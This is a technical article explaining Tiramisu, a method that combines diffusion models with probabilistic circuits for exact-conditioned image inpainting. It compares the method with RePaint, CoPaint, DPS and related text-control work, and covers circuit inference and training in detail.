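# Guy Van den Broeck's tractable steering of diffusion models for image inpainting

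## The inpainting task, the two kinds of model, and the earlier work on text

Image inpainting means filling in the missing pixels of an image so that they fit the known ones. A mask marks which pixels are missing, and it can be anything from a thin scratch to a frame that hides nearly the whole picture. Filling a small hole taklittle more than continuing the surrounding texture, but a large one needs new content. If a mask hides half of a face, the new half needs a matching eye, the same skin tone, and hair that continues across the boundary.

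In *Image Inpainting via Tractable Steering of Diffusion Models*, Anji Liu, Mathias Niepert and Guy Van den Broeck (2024) propose using two models together to fill in missing pixels. Liu and Van den Broeck were at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Niepert was at the University of Stuttgart. The first model is a diffusion model, a neural generator that produces photorealistic images but has no exact way to take known pixels into account. The second is a probabilistic circuit, a type of tractable probabilistic model. Such models are generative models whose restricted structure makes it possible to compute certain probabilities exactly and fast. A circuit produces worse images, but it can compute the distribution of the missing pixels given the known ones. The method, called Tiramisu, blends the two models' predictions while the diffusion model generates the image.

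Many earlier systems learned inpainting directly from training images with holes in them. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Coherent Image Inpainting Using Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, object that this takes a lot of computation and generalises poorly to kinds of damage not seen in training. Tiramisu and competing methods instead use a diffusion model already trained to generate whole images, leaving the model unchanged and intervening only during generation.

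### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. Its training data come from the reverse process. Take a clean image $x_0$, written as a long list of pixel values. At each step $t$, shrink the image slightly and add Gaussian noise of variance $\beta_t$. Since Gaussian noise added to Gaussian noise is still Gaussian, one can jump to any noise level in a single move:

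$$x_t = \sqrt{s_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-s_t}\,\varepsilon, \qquad s_t = (1-\beta_1)(1-\beta_2)\cdots(1-\beta_t),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise. The number $s_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so the last image in the chain, $x_T$, is practically pure noise.

Generation runs the chain backwards. Each denoising step has two parts: guess the clean image from the noisy one, then add back slightly less noise than before. In symbols, with $\tilde{x}_0$ for the guessed clean image,

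$$p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t) = \sum_{\tilde{x}_0} q(x_{t-1}\mid \tilde{x}_0, x_t)\; p(\tilde{x}_0\mid x_t).$$

The re-noising factor $q$ has a simple closed form, and the neural network learns only the other factor, the guess $p(\tilde{x}_0\mid x_t)$.

That guess is fully factorised, meaning that the network outputs a separate distribution for each pixel and treats the pixels as independent given $x_t$. Finished images are still coherent because every step feeds the whole noisy image back into the network, so dependence between pixels builds up over many steps. Within a single step, though, the guess cannot represent a constraint such as "both eyes are brown or both are blue".

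### Why the known pixels are hard to impose

Now suppose some pixels are known. Write $x_0^{k}$ for their values. For coherent inpainting, each denoising step should draw its clean image from the constrained posterior, the distribution of the clean image given both the current noisy image and the known pixels. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\tilde{x}_0\mid x_t, x_0^{k}) = \frac{1}{Z}\; p(\tilde{x}_0\mid x_t)\;\mathbb{1}[\tilde{x}_0^{k} = x_0^{k}].$$

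The last factor equals 1 if the guessed image agrees with every known pixel and 0 otherwise, and $Z$ rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to 1.

An obvious way to use the formula is rejection sampling, which means drawing clean images without regard to the constraint and discarding those that violate it. If the mask reveals a tenth of a 256 × 256 image, a draw must match about 6,500 pixels, and practically none will. Gupta, Jalal and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable*, find that rejection sampling is accurate when the measurements are slightly noisy, but takes time exponential in the number of measurements.

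With a fully factorised guess, the formula is easy to evaluate without sampling, but the answer is useless. The indicator sets the known pixels to their values and leaves the distribution of every missing pixel unchanged. Inferring the right half of a face from the left requires the dependence between pixels, which a factorised guess leaves out. So the practical methods approximate.

The simplest of them is RePaint. At every step, Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues (2022), in *RePaint*, let the diffusion model produce the next noisy image and then overwrite its known region with a copy of the true pixels, noised to the same level:

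$$x_{t-1} = m\,a + (1-m)\,b,$$

where $a$ is the noised copy, $b$ is the model's output, and $m$, applied pixel by pixel, is 1 at known pixels and 0 elsewhere. (Liu and colleagues describe the overwriting as happening in the clean guess; in the original it happens in the noisy image.) The trouble is that the noised copy takes no account of what the model has just generated beside it. In one example the hole in a picture of a dog came back full of fur, of the right texture and in the wrong place. The remedy of Lugmayr and colleagues is to add noise to the combined image again, go back a step or several, and repeat, which gives the network more chances to reconcile the two regions. The benefit levels off at about ten repetitions, and the cost rises with each one.

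Repetition helps, but it doesn't make the procedure correct. In *A Theoretical Justification for Image Inpainting using Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Rout, Parulekar and colleagues (2023) prove in a simplified linear setting that RePaint has a bias that hampers recovery of the true image, even when the diffusion has only two states. *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (2026) still includes RePaint as a way to fill dead regions in particle-detector data.

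CoPaint, the method of Zhang and colleagues and the one on which Tiramisu is built, pulls instead of overwriting. It treats the entire noisy image as adjustable, missing region included, and looks for a version that leads to the right known pixels. Ideally one would run the whole denoising chain to its end, measure the mismatch, and trace its gradient back through every step. That costs far too much, so CoPaint uses the network's one-step guess $f(x_t)$ as a stand-in for the finished image. At the start of the chain it adjusts $x_T$ by gradient steps to reduce

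$$\tfrac12\lVert x_T\rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2\xi^2}\,\lVert x_0^{k} - f(x_T)^{k}\rVert^2 ,$$

and it makes similar corrections at the later steps. The first term keeps the noise plausible as noise, and the second, with a small $\xi$, punishes disagreement with the known pixels. Early on, the one-step guess is a poor forecast of the final image. The error shrinks as denoising proceeds and can reach zero at the last step, so the known pixels do end up right. But gradient steps of this kind look for one highly probable image, which is a different thing from a fair draw from the constrained posterior.

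DPS (diffusion posterior sampling) also follows gradients. Chung, Kim and colleagues (2022) designed it in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling for General Noisy Inverse Problems* for a wider class of problems, in which one observes an image only through some measurement. Ideally, each step would use the probability of the measurement averaged over all the clean images that $x_t$ might lead to. DPS instead evaluates that probability at the average of those images. As *Decoupled Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems on Function Spaces* (2026) notes, this shortcut is exact only if the probability of the measurement is a straight-line function of the clean image. For a Gaussian measurement the function is a bell curve, so the error also occurs in inpainting. How much this error matters varies. On a two-dimensional test problem, *Improving Diffusion Inverse Problem Solving with Decoupled Noise Annealing*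 (2024) shows DPS converging to wrong solutions, though the measurement there is nonlinear and inpainting's is linear.

### Could a better algorithm fix this?

If the usual assumptions of complexity theory hold, there are distributions that a diffusion model can sample quickly but for which sampling given a measurement takes more than polynomial time. Gupta and colleagues construct such distributions using a one-way function $f$ from cryptography, which is easy to compute and hard to invert. The first part of each "image" encodes a random string $s$, and the last part encodes $f(s)$. Such an image is easy to generate, but filling in the first part from the last means inverting $f$. The measurement reveals some of the coordinates with a little noise, so this is essentially an inpainting problem. Under a stronger assumption about one-way functions, no method does much better than rejection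 sampling.

Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, give a more detailed account of when one can sample efficiently from $p(x)\,e^{r(x)}$, suitably normalised, where $p$ is the diffusion model's distribution and $r$ is a reward that favours some images over others. Efficient sampling is always possible if $r$ is linear, because it is enough to shift the network's input and add a constant vector to its output. It is also possible if $r$ is a quadratic that grows along a few directions. If $r$ falls off quadratically, even along a single direction, the problem is intractable in the worst case. Inpainting belongs to this last case, because its reward is minus the squared mismatch with the known pixels. However, the proof for a single direction relies on a weighted sum of all coordinates with exponentially large weights, which no mask produces,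 and it does not rule out an algorithm whose running time grows with the size of those weights. The construction of Gupta and colleagues is therefore more informative about masks.

Steering always balances reward against closeness to the original model. *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (2026), by the same three authors, shows that concave rewards, including the inpainting reward, become tractable if one measures closeness by how far samples have to move instead of by the usual comparison of probabilities. With squared distance, however, the optimal way to match the known pixels is to generate an unrelated image and change only those pixels, which produces the incoherent pasted image that steering was meant to avoid.

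These are all worst-case results, and photographs do not encode one-way functions. The results rule out a fast procedure that works for every diffusion model, but not one that uses additional structure in the distribution of images. Tiramisu gets that structure from a second model.

### Probabilistic circuits

A probabilistic circuit (from here on, "the circuit") represents a distribution over many variables as a network of three kinds of node. An input node holds a simple distribution $f_n$ over one variable, say the brightness of one pixel. A product node multiplies the values of its children, and a sum node takes their weighted average:

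$$\text{input: } p_n(x) = f_n(x), \qquad \text{product: } p_n(x) = \prod_{c} p_c(x), \qquad \text{sum: } p_n(x) = \sum_{c} \theta_{n,c}\, p_c(x).$$

Here $c$ runs over the children of $n$, and the weights $\theta_{n,c}$ of each sum node add up to 1. Evaluating the input nodes and working upwards to the single root gives the probability of a complete image. Training adjusts the weights and input distributions to make the training data as probable as possible.

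Two restrictions on the circuit's structure make it tractable. Decomposability requires the children of a product node to cover disjoint sets of variables. Smoothness requires the children of a sum node to cover the same set of variables.

Smoothness and decomposability make it possible to compute the probability of the known pixels alone efficiently. This probability is the sum of the probabilities of all possible fillings of the missing pixels, which has astronomically many terms when written out. At a sum node, the sum of a weighted average is the weighted average of the sums. At a product node, decomposability ensures that the factors share no variables, so the sum splits into a product of smaller sums, since $\sum_{a,b} f(a)g(b) = \sum_a f(a)\cdot\sum_b g(b)$. The summation can therefore be moved down to the input nodes, where each distribution adds up to 1. In practice, one sets the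 input nodes of all missing pixels to 1 and makes a single upward pass, which takes time proportional to the number of connections. Smoothness is needed because if one branch of a sum node lacked a missing variable, summing over that variable would count the branch once for every possible value.

A circuit can represent dependence between pixels, which a factorised guess cannot. In a small example, a sum node averages two product nodes with equal weight. Each product node treats two pixels as independent, and each pixel is dark with probability 0.9 under the first node and 0.1 under the second. Before anything is known, each pixel is dark with probability 0.5, and both are dark with probability $0.5\times0.81 + 0.5\times0.01 = 0.41$. Once we learn that the first is dark, the probability that the second is dark rises to $0.41/0.5 = 0.82$. The circuit gives this conditional probability exactly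 in two passes. The full constrained posterior also involves the noisy image $x_t$ and needs a somewhat longer computation.

Circuits are less expressive than neural networks because they can only average and multiply simple distributions under the two wiring rules, while a neural network can combine its inputs in almost any way. Liu and colleagues report that circuits have reached competitive likelihoods on small images, such as those in CIFAR, but acknowledge a gap in modelling 256 × 256 images directly. Their method therefore uses the circuit for conditioning and the diffusion model for detail.

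### The precedent in text

The division of labour between the two kinds of model comes from work on language. A language model such as GPT-2 gives the probability of the next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. It has the same problem as the diffusion model when the sentence must contain "snow" somewhere. To weigh the next token properly, one would have to add up the probabilities of all continuations that contain "snow", and there are exponentially many.

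Zhang, Dang and colleagues, including Van den Broeck, get around this in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (2023) by using a smaller model as a stand-in for the language model. Their system, GeLaTo, trains a hidden Markov model on sentences sampled from GPT2-large so that it imitates the larger model. A hidden Markov model is a simple sequence model and a special case of a probabilistic circuit. It moves among a fixed set of hidden states, here 4,096, and emits one token at each step. Since the future depends on the past only through the current state, a recursion can compute the exact probability, under this model, that all the required keywords will still appear.

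GeLaTo combines the two models in one of two ways. Let $x_{1:t}$ be the text so far and $c$ the keyword constraint. If the language model has had no training on the keyword task, the rule is

$$p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t}, c)\;\propto\; p_{\text{HMM}}(c\mid x_{1:t+1})\; p_{\text{LM}}(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t}).$$

This is Bayes' rule with the hidden Markov model filling in the term that the language model cannot supply. It rests on the assumption that fluency and the keywords have no bearing on each other once the text up to the next token is fixed. The assumption fails if the language model has already learned to use keywords from its prompt. For that case the rule is a weighted geometric mean,

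$$p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t}, c)\;\propto\; p_{\text{HMM}}(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t}, c)^{w}\; p_{\text{LM}}(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})^{1-w},$$

which treats the two models as differently biased predictors of the same thing. The weight $w$ was 0.3, and anything from 0.1 to 0.8 still beat the earlier systems. Tiramisu uses the geometric mean, with the diffusion model in the language model's place.

Under either rule the keywords are certain to appear, even if the hidden Markov model imitates GPT2-large crudely. The hidden Markov model assigns probability zero to any token that would make the constraint impossible to satisfy, and multiplying by that zero rules the token out. But fluency did improve as it came to fit GPT2-large better.

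In the CommonGen benchmark, systems must write a natural sentence using three to five given concepts. GeLaTo included every concept in every test sentence. With task-specific training, it also scored 34.1 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written references, compared with 28.2 for the best earlier system with a reported test score. Human judges saw a smaller difference, giving GeLaTo 2.60 overall and a rival called NADO 2.54. They rated NADO marginally higher on plausibility and quality.

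The guarantee matters less for images than for text, because copying the known pixels into the finished picture satisfies the constraint. The circuit is useful only if it makes the rest of the picture consistent with those pixels.

Two later systems from Van den Broeck's group widened the range of constraints. One is Ctrl-G, which Zhang, Kung and colleagues presented in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (2024). It accepts any rule that a finite automaton can check while reading the text from left to right, such as a required phrase, a word count or a combination of these. Its closest task to inpainting is inserting text into a gap. The language model, with 7 billion parameters, receives only the text before the gap, so the hidden Markov model alone has to steer the insertion towards the text after it. Ctrl-G met the stated constraints every time, and in 79% of cases human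 raters also scored its insertion above 3 out of 5. GPT-4, which had the constraints in its prompt, met both criteria in 24% of cases.

*TRACE Back from the Future* (Yidou-Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) presents TRACE, a method for steering text towards attributes such as non-toxicity, for which no exact test exists. A small classifier gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights to score the text. TRACE then uses the hidden Markov model to compute the exact expected score over all of that model's possible continuations. This steers the text towards the attribute but doesn't guarantee it. On GPT2-large, TRACE cut the average maximum toxicity from 0.385 to 0.163 and took about 20% more generation time. Exact computation alone accounted for little of this reduction, since toxicity fell only to 0.353 without an extra transformation that pushes middling classifier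 scores towards 0 or 1.

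## Computing the constrained posterior exactly with a probabilistic circuit

Since imposing the known pixels on the diffusion model's factorised guess tells us nothing about the missing ones, Liu and colleagues also apply Bayes' rule "from the other side". They start from a distribution over clean images that already fit the known pixels, and then take the noisy image into account:

$$p(\tilde{x}_0\mid x_t, x_0^{k}) = \frac{1}{Z}\; q(x_t\mid \tilde{x}_0)\; p(\tilde{x}_0\mid x_0^{k}).$$

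The factor $q(x_t\mid\tilde{x}_0)$ is the likelihood of getting the noisy image $x_t$ by adding noise to the clean image $\tilde{x}_0$. It has an exact formula because the designer of a diffusion model chooses the noise distribution. The circuit supplies the other factor. It is trained only on clean images, and the same circuit works for every noise level and mask.

$Z$ is hard to compute because it sums over all possible clean images. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 variables (three colour values per pixel) with 256 levels each, so the sum has $256^{3072}$ terms. A circuit can still compute it if the function multiplying the circuit's distribution is a product of factors, one for each variable.

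### One weight per pixel

The noise in a diffusion model is independent from pixel to pixel, so the likelihood of the whole noisy image is a product of single-pixel likelihoods. The known pixels impose a constraint that also splits, since an image fits them all only if it fits each one. The constrained posterior therefore becomes

$$p(\tilde{x}_0\mid x_t, x_0^{k}) = \frac{1}{Z}\; p(\tilde{x}_0)\prod_i w_i(\tilde{x}_0^{i}), \qquad w_i(v) = \begin{cases} q(x_t^{i}\mid v) & \text{if pixel } i \text{ is missing,}\\ \mathbb{1}[v = x_0^{i}] & \text{if pixel } i \text{ is known,}\end{cases}$$

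where $p(\tilde{x}_0)$ is the circuit's distribution of clean images and $v$ stands for a possible value of the pixel. A known pixel has a noise likelihood too, but with the value fixed it is a constant, and $Z$ absorbs it.

Liu and colleagues call each $w_i$ soft evidence, meaning a weight on each possible value of one variable. A known pixel is the extreme case, with all the weight on one value. For a missing pixel the weights follow a bell curve,

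$$w_i(v)\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x_t^{i}-\sqrt{s_t}\,v)^2}{2(1-s_t)}\right),$$

which sharpens as denoising proceeds. Suppose that pixel values run from −1 (black) to 1 (white) and that the noisy value is 0.5. Near the start of generation, with $s_t = 0.01$, white gets only 1.1 times the weight of black. The noisy value then carries almost no information, and the known pixels largely determine the answer. With $s_t = 0.9$, white gets about 13,000 times the weight of black, and the known pixels can rarely overturn that.

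Other authors use the term "soft evidence" differently. *Reliable Uncertain Evidence Modeling in Bayesian Networks by Credal Networks* (2018) calls likelihood weights "virtual evidence" and uses "soft evidence" for a new distribution that replaces the variable's old one. If a variable equals 1 with probability 0.45 and the evidence is 0.3 for 1 and 0.7 for 0, treating these numbers as likelihood weights lowers the probability to $0.135/0.52 \approx 0.26$, while treating them as a replacement distribution sets it to 0.3. Tiramisu uses likelihood weights throughout, so only their ratio matters. *An explication of uncertain evidence in Bayesian networks* acknowledges that the vocabulary is unsettled.

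### The forward and backward passes

The diffusion model predicts a separate distribution for each pixel, and the circuit's output must take the same form before the two models can be blended. Liu and colleagues compute it in two passes through the circuit. Fixing one pixel at one value, making an upward pass, and repeating this for every value of every pixel would give the same result, but would take 786,432 passes for the 32 × 32 colour image.

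The forward pass runs from the input nodes up to the root and stores a number $\mathrm{fw}_n$ at every node. An input node for pixel $i$ stores the average weight under its own distribution,

$$\mathrm{fw}_n = \sum_v f_n(v)\,w_i(v),$$

and the product and sum nodes then multiply and average as usual. The value at the root is $Z$. If every weight of a missing pixel is 1, its input nodes store 1, which is the rule for summing out a variable with no evidence at all.

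The backward pass runs from the root down and stores a second number, $\mathrm{bk}_n$. The root gets 1. A sum node divides its backward value among its children in proportion to what each contributed to its forward value. A product node hands its full value to every child. A node with several parents adds up what comes from each of them. If sum and product nodes alternate, and every input node sits below product nodes, this amounts to

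$$\mathrm{bk}_n = \begin{cases} \displaystyle\sum_{m} \frac{\theta_{m,n}\,\mathrm{fw}_n}{\mathrm{fw}_m}\;\mathrm{bk}_m & \text{if } n \text{ is a product node,}\\[2ex] \displaystyle\sum_{m} \mathrm{bk}_m & \text{if } n \text{ is a sum or input node,}\end{cases}$$

where $m$ runs over the parents of $n$. One can rearrange any other circuit into this layout in linear time.

To read off the answer for pixel $i$, collect its input nodes, a set $S_i$, and compute

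$$p(\tilde{x}_0^{i}=v\mid x_t,x_0^{k}) = \sum_{n\in S_i} \mathrm{bk}_n\,\frac{f_n(v)\,w_i(v)}{\mathrm{fw}_n}.$$

Each fraction is the pixel's posterior according to one input node, and the backward values determine the weight of each posterior. Theorem 1 of Liu and colleagues shows that the posterior probability of every value of every variable can be computed in time proportional to the number of connections in the circuit. This holds for any smooth and decomposable circuit over discrete variables, with any choice of one weight function per variable.

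### A worked example

For example, a circuit over two black-and-white pixels, $X_1$ and $X_2$, could have a root that averages two product nodes, A and B, with equal weight. Under A, $X_1$ equals 1 with probability 0.9 and $X_2$ equals 1 with probability 0.8. Under B, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. The mask reveals that $X_1 = 1$ and hides $X_2$. The noisy value of $X_2$ gives weight 0.3 to 1 and 0.7 to 0.

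| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Input node for $X_1$, forward | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Input node for $X_2$, forward | 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38 | 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.66 |
| Product node, forward | 0.342 | 0.132 |
| Product node, backward | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Posterior for $X_2=1$ under this node alone | 0.24 / 0.38 = 0.632 | 0.03 / 0.66 = 0.045 |

The forward value of the root is $0.5\times0.342+0.5\times0.132 = 0.237$. A contributed 0.171 of this, so its backward value is $0.171/0.237 = 0.72$, and B's is the remaining 0.28. Finally, weighting the last row of the table by these shares gives a probability of 0.468 that $X_2 = 1$.

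With no evidence, the probability would be 0.45. The known pixel alone would raise it to 0.673, because $X_1 = 1$ makes A much more likely than B, and $X_2$ is usually 1 under A. The noisy value alone would lower it to 0.260. A model that treated the pixels as independent would still give 0.260 when $X_1$ is also known.

### Why the answer is right

The proof treats the two passes separately. For the forward pass, it works up from the input nodes and shows that every node stores the weighted sum of its distribution over all settings of the variables below it. Decomposability and smoothness justify the product and sum steps, just as they do when summing out missing pixels without weights.

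For the backward pass, the key fact is that $\mathrm{bk}_n$ measures how strongly the root depends on node $n$. If one replaces $\mathrm{fw}_n$ with some other value $\mathrm{fw}'_n$, the root changes from $Z$ to

$$(1-\mathrm{bk}_n)\,Z + \mathrm{bk}_n\,Z\,\frac{\mathrm{fw}'_n}{\mathrm{fw}_n}.$$

Doubling a node with a backward value of 0.72 therefore raises the root by 72%. Setting all of pixel $i$'s weights to zero except the one on value $v$ changes each of the pixel's input nodes from $\mathrm{fw}_n$ to $f_n(v)\,w_i(v)$. Decomposability prevents any product from containing two input nodes for the same pixel, so the effects on the root add up. The backward values of these input nodes sum to 1, because sum nodes split their backward value among their children and each product node has a single child that covers pixel $i$. The constant terms therefore cancel, and dividing the new root by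 the old one gives the formula for the posterior.

The version of that formula in the main text of Liu and colleagues' paper omits the division by $\mathrm{fw}_n$. In the example, after rescaling, it gives 0.396 instead of 0.468. The omission is probably a misprint, since their appendix proves the relation above with the ratio $\mathrm{fw}'_n/\mathrm{fw}_n$. The two versions agree whenever the missing pixels have flat weights.

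Much of this algorithm comes from earlier work on Bayesian networks, which describe a distribution through a graph of dependences between variables. Darwiche (2013), in *A Differential Approach to Inference in Bayesian Networks*, turns such a network into a polynomial with a 0-or-1 indicator for every value of every variable. An upward pass evaluates the polynomial, and a downward pass finds all its derivatives, which give the posterior of every variable. Chan, in *Incorporating Uncertain Evidence Into Arithmetic Circuits Representing Probability Distributions*, lets the indicators take other non-negative values to express uncertain evidence, and again obtains all the single-variable answers from a downward pass. Theorem 1 is close to these results. Liu and colleagues add the observation that a denoising step with known pixels is a query of this kind.

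Training a circuit also uses these backward values. *Scaling Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (2024) calls them flows and proves that each one equals the derivative of the logarithm of the root with respect to the logarithm of the node. The paper introduces PyJuice, a library that stores probabilities as logarithms and processes connections in blocks, so that a graphics processor can handle them as matrix multiplications. Even a computation that is linear in the size of the circuit can be slow, because circuits can be very large. The largest layer in one of the paper's benchmarks has 30 million connections. The PyJuice tutorial *Query a PC* runs a query with soft evidence on a two-variable circuit much like the one above.

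### What "exact" covers

The computation is exact for the circuit's distribution, which is not the true distribution of images. If the circuit has learned the wrong dependence between pixels, the two passes carry that error into the result. In the example, suppose the true probability of $X_2=1$ under A were 0.6 but the circuit had learned 0.8. The correct answer would be 0.308, but the algorithm would return 0.468. Exact inference removes the error caused by the approximate conditioning in RePaint, CoPaint and DPS, but it does not correct errors in the learned model.

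The formula also assumes that $x_t$ is a clean image plus fresh Gaussian noise. During generation, $x_t$ is the output of earlier denoising steps, so the assumption holds only to the extent that those steps were accurate. The diffusion network depends on the same assumption.

Another limit is that the circuit outputs a separate exact distribution for each pixel. It uses the dependence between pixels to compute these distributions, but the distributions don't include that dependence. If both pixels in the example were missing and there were no evidence, the circuit would give a 37% probability to both being 1. Drawing each pixel independently from its exact distribution would make both 1 only 25% of the time. So even with a perfect circuit, a single blended step can't guarantee that two eyes match.

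Theorem 1 applies only to constraints that split into a product of one weight per variable. Masks and independent noise both do. A blurred photograph doesn't, because each measurement mixes several pixels. The requirement that two pixels be equal doesn't either. Writing it as $w_1(x_1)\,w_2(x_2)$ would require positive weights on every value of each pixel, and the product would then also be positive for unequal pairs.

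Dividing the constraint into cases can sometimes solve this problem. Two pixels are equal if both are 1 or both are 0, and each case splits into a separate condition on each pixel. The two cases can't occur together, so their probabilities add. In the example circuit, without other evidence, two forward passes give 0.37 for each case, so the pixels are equal with probability 0.74. But the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Ctrl-G avoided this growth for text when a finite automaton can check the rule, but Tiramisu has no equivalent method for images.

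### Logical constraints on whole images

In *Logical Guidance for the Exact Composition of Diffusion Models*, Alesiani, Warrell, Niepert and colleagues (2026) address constraints that combine several properties of an image, such as "a blue 1 or a red 9". Their method, LogDiff, uses a circuit to represent the logical formula, whereas Tiramisu uses one to represent the distribution of images. A diffusion model trained on the individual properties provides a direction towards each one, and a classifier or the diffusion model itself estimates the probability of each property given the current noisy image.

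The aim is to find the right direction for the whole formula $\varphi$, which is the gradient $s(\varphi) = \nabla_{x_t}\log p(\varphi\mid x_t)$. For "a and b", with a and b independent given the noisy image, the probabilities multiply and the directions add. For "a or b", with a and b mutually exclusive, the rule is

$$s(a\lor b) = \frac{p(a\mid x_t)\,s(a) + p(b\mid x_t)\,s(b)}{p(a\mid x_t)+p(b\mid x_t)}.$$

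If a blue 1 currently has probability 0.3 and a red 9 has probability 0.1, the direction toward the blue 1 gets three quarters of the weight. The usual method gives each direction half the weight at every step. This can produce a compromise that satisfies neither option, such as an orange digit for "red or yellow".

LogDiff's guidance is exact if the two sides of every AND are independent given the noisy image, the two sides of every OR are either independent or mutually exclusive, and the probabilities of the simple properties are correct. Alesiani and colleagues prove that any satisfiable formula has an equivalent circuit that meets the first two conditions if the properties behave like independent categories, such as digit and colour, or form a strict hierarchy, such as species within genera. But for independent categories, the circuit built in the proof lists every allowed combination,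 so it may be very large.

These conditions rule out using LogDiff for masks. The constraint "every known pixel has its correct value" is an AND over all the known pixels, and the pixels of an image are not independent given the noisy image. Assuming independence is also the mistake in the fully factorised guess.

LogDiff does well on its own kind of task. Alesiani and colleagues generated images from random formulas with up to five AND and OR operators and had a classifier check whether each image satisfied its formula. With five operators, 94.4% of LogDiff's images passed on CMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, compared with 75.2% for fixed weights. On Shapes3D, a set of simple rendered scenes, 87.6% passed, compared with 57.9% for fixed weights. Some of these formulas are easy to satisfy by accident, since images generated without guidance passed 48.9% of the time on CMNIST and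 33.2% on Shapes3D.

The gain comes from OR. For a single AND, the two methods use the same rule and both score 80.4% on CMNIST. For a single NOT, the fixed weights do slightly better, scoring 99.5% against 96.5%. On face photographs, the gain for OR is small, from 93% to 97%.

The 80.4% also shows how far practice falls short of the theory, since exact guidance would satisfy the formula every time, apart from classifier errors. The conditions may hold only roughly, and the rules can magnify errors in the estimated probabilities. For example, to steer away from a property with probability $p$, LogDiff multiplies the property's direction by $-p/(1-p)$. If the true probability is 0.90 but the estimate is 0.95, the size of that factor is 19 instead of 9.

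## Running the method on 256 × 256 images

A 256 × 256 colour image has 196,608 variables, and Liu and colleagues had no circuit that could model so many well. For each dataset, they therefore use a network that compresses images into codes, and they train a circuit on those codes. At each guided denoising step, they translate the evidence from pixels into codes, run the two passes through the circuit, translate the output back into pixels, and blend it with the diffusion model's prediction.

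### Compressing the image into 256 codes

The compression network is VQ-GAN, which has an encoder, a decoder and a codebook (a learned table of vectors). The encoder turns an image into a 16 × 16 grid of vectors, roughly one for each patch of 16 × 16 pixels, and replaces each vector with the nearest one in the codebook. The row number of each chosen entry is a latent code, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the 256 codes. VQ-GAN takes this scheme from the older VQ-VAE and adds a discriminator loss to the training, as *Diffusion Image Generation with Explicit Modeling of Data Manifold Geometry* (2026) describes. The discriminator is a network that learns to distinguish real images from rebuilt ones, and its output is used to train the decoder to produce realistic images.

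The codebook has 1,024 entries for CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits, and 16,384 entries for ImageNet (photographs of many kinds of object) and LSUN-Bedroom. An image takes about 1.6 million bits as raw pixels, but its codes take 2,560 bits for CelebA-HQ and 3,584 for the other two sets. This compression loses fine detail, which Liu and colleagues accept because the circuit only has to get the content right, such as where the eyes and hair go. The diffusion model handles the colour match between neighbouring pixels.

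Van den Broeck and his coauthors chose VQ-GAN because discrete codes make a circuit easier to train. Each input node is then a table with one probability per code. But a code is both a row number and a vector, and a model of the row numbers alone discards the geometry of the vectors, as *Purrception* (2025) notes. At the start of training, the circuit treats two codes for nearly identical patches of skin as no more related than a code for skin and a code for sky. It can learn only from the training images that the two skin codes occur in the same places.

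### Training the circuit on complete images

The circuit's structure comes from repeatedly halving the 16 × 16 grid of codes. Below the root, product nodes split the grid into left and right halves or top and bottom halves, and sum nodes mix these alternatives. Each half splits the same way, and after eight halvings every piece is a single code.

Liu and colleagues also tie parameters, meaning that parts of the circuit share them. All 256 single-code positions use one set, and all 2 × 2 blocks use another. The reason given is that a small patch of image looks much the same wherever it occurs. That is doubtful for portraits, where eyes rarely appear in a corner, but the larger regions keep separate weights, so the circuit can still learn which small patches belong where.

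The weights are harder to find than the structure. One can read each sum node as a hidden choice among its children, but the training images have no labels for the right choices. Liu and colleagues begin with latent variable distillation, which takes these missing labels from a neural generative model. The model groups pieces of images by content, and the circuit starts with its hidden states matched to those groups. Two of them had found in earlier work that larger circuits soon stopped improving without such help.

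They then refine the weights by 200 iterations of expectation-maximisation. Each iteration has two parts. First, a forward and a backward pass for every image in a batch compute how much of that image's probability flows through each connection. Second, each sum node resets its weights in proportion to the total flows:

$$\theta_{n,c}\;\leftarrow\;(1-\eta)\,\theta_{n,c} + \eta\,\frac{F_{n,c}}{\sum_{c'}F_{n,c'}},$$

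where $F_{n,c}$ is the flow from node $n$ to its child $c$, added up over the batch, and $\eta$ is the step size.

In the two-pixel circuit used earlier, the root gives A and B a weight of 0.5 each. For an image with both pixels equal to 1, 97% of the flow goes through A. For an image with both equal to 0, 3% does. If a batch contains two images of the first kind and one of the second, A's average share is 0.66, and with $\eta = 1$ that becomes its new weight. Liu and colleagues use a step size of 1 with batches of 20,000 images, so each batch replaces the old weights. They describe the resulting circuits as competitive with GPT-style networks in the probability they assign to the codes.

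### How circuit training has advanced since

The update above has a weakness when a batch covers only part of the data. It applies the same step size at every sum node, including nodes that had almost nothing to do with the images in the batch. Liu and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Rethinking Probabilistic Circuit Parameter Learning*, trace the problem to what expectation-maximisation optimises. They show that a full pass over the data maximises a straight-line approximation of the log-likelihood, minus a penalty for moving away from the current distribution. A small batch carries less information, so they increase the penalty. For a single image, the new rule is

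$$\theta_{n,c}\;\propto\;\theta_{n,c} + \eta\,\frac{F_n}{T_n}\,\frac{F_{n,c}}{F_n},$$

where $F_n$ is the image's flow through node $n$, and $T_n$ is the flow the node would get on average if the circuit generated its own images. A node that matters more than usual for this image takes a larger step. In their example, a circuit mixes two bell curves and receives one data point near the left one. The ratio $F_n/T_n$ is 1.9996 for the left node and 0.0004 for the right, so the right node barely changes. The older rule would have shifted both.

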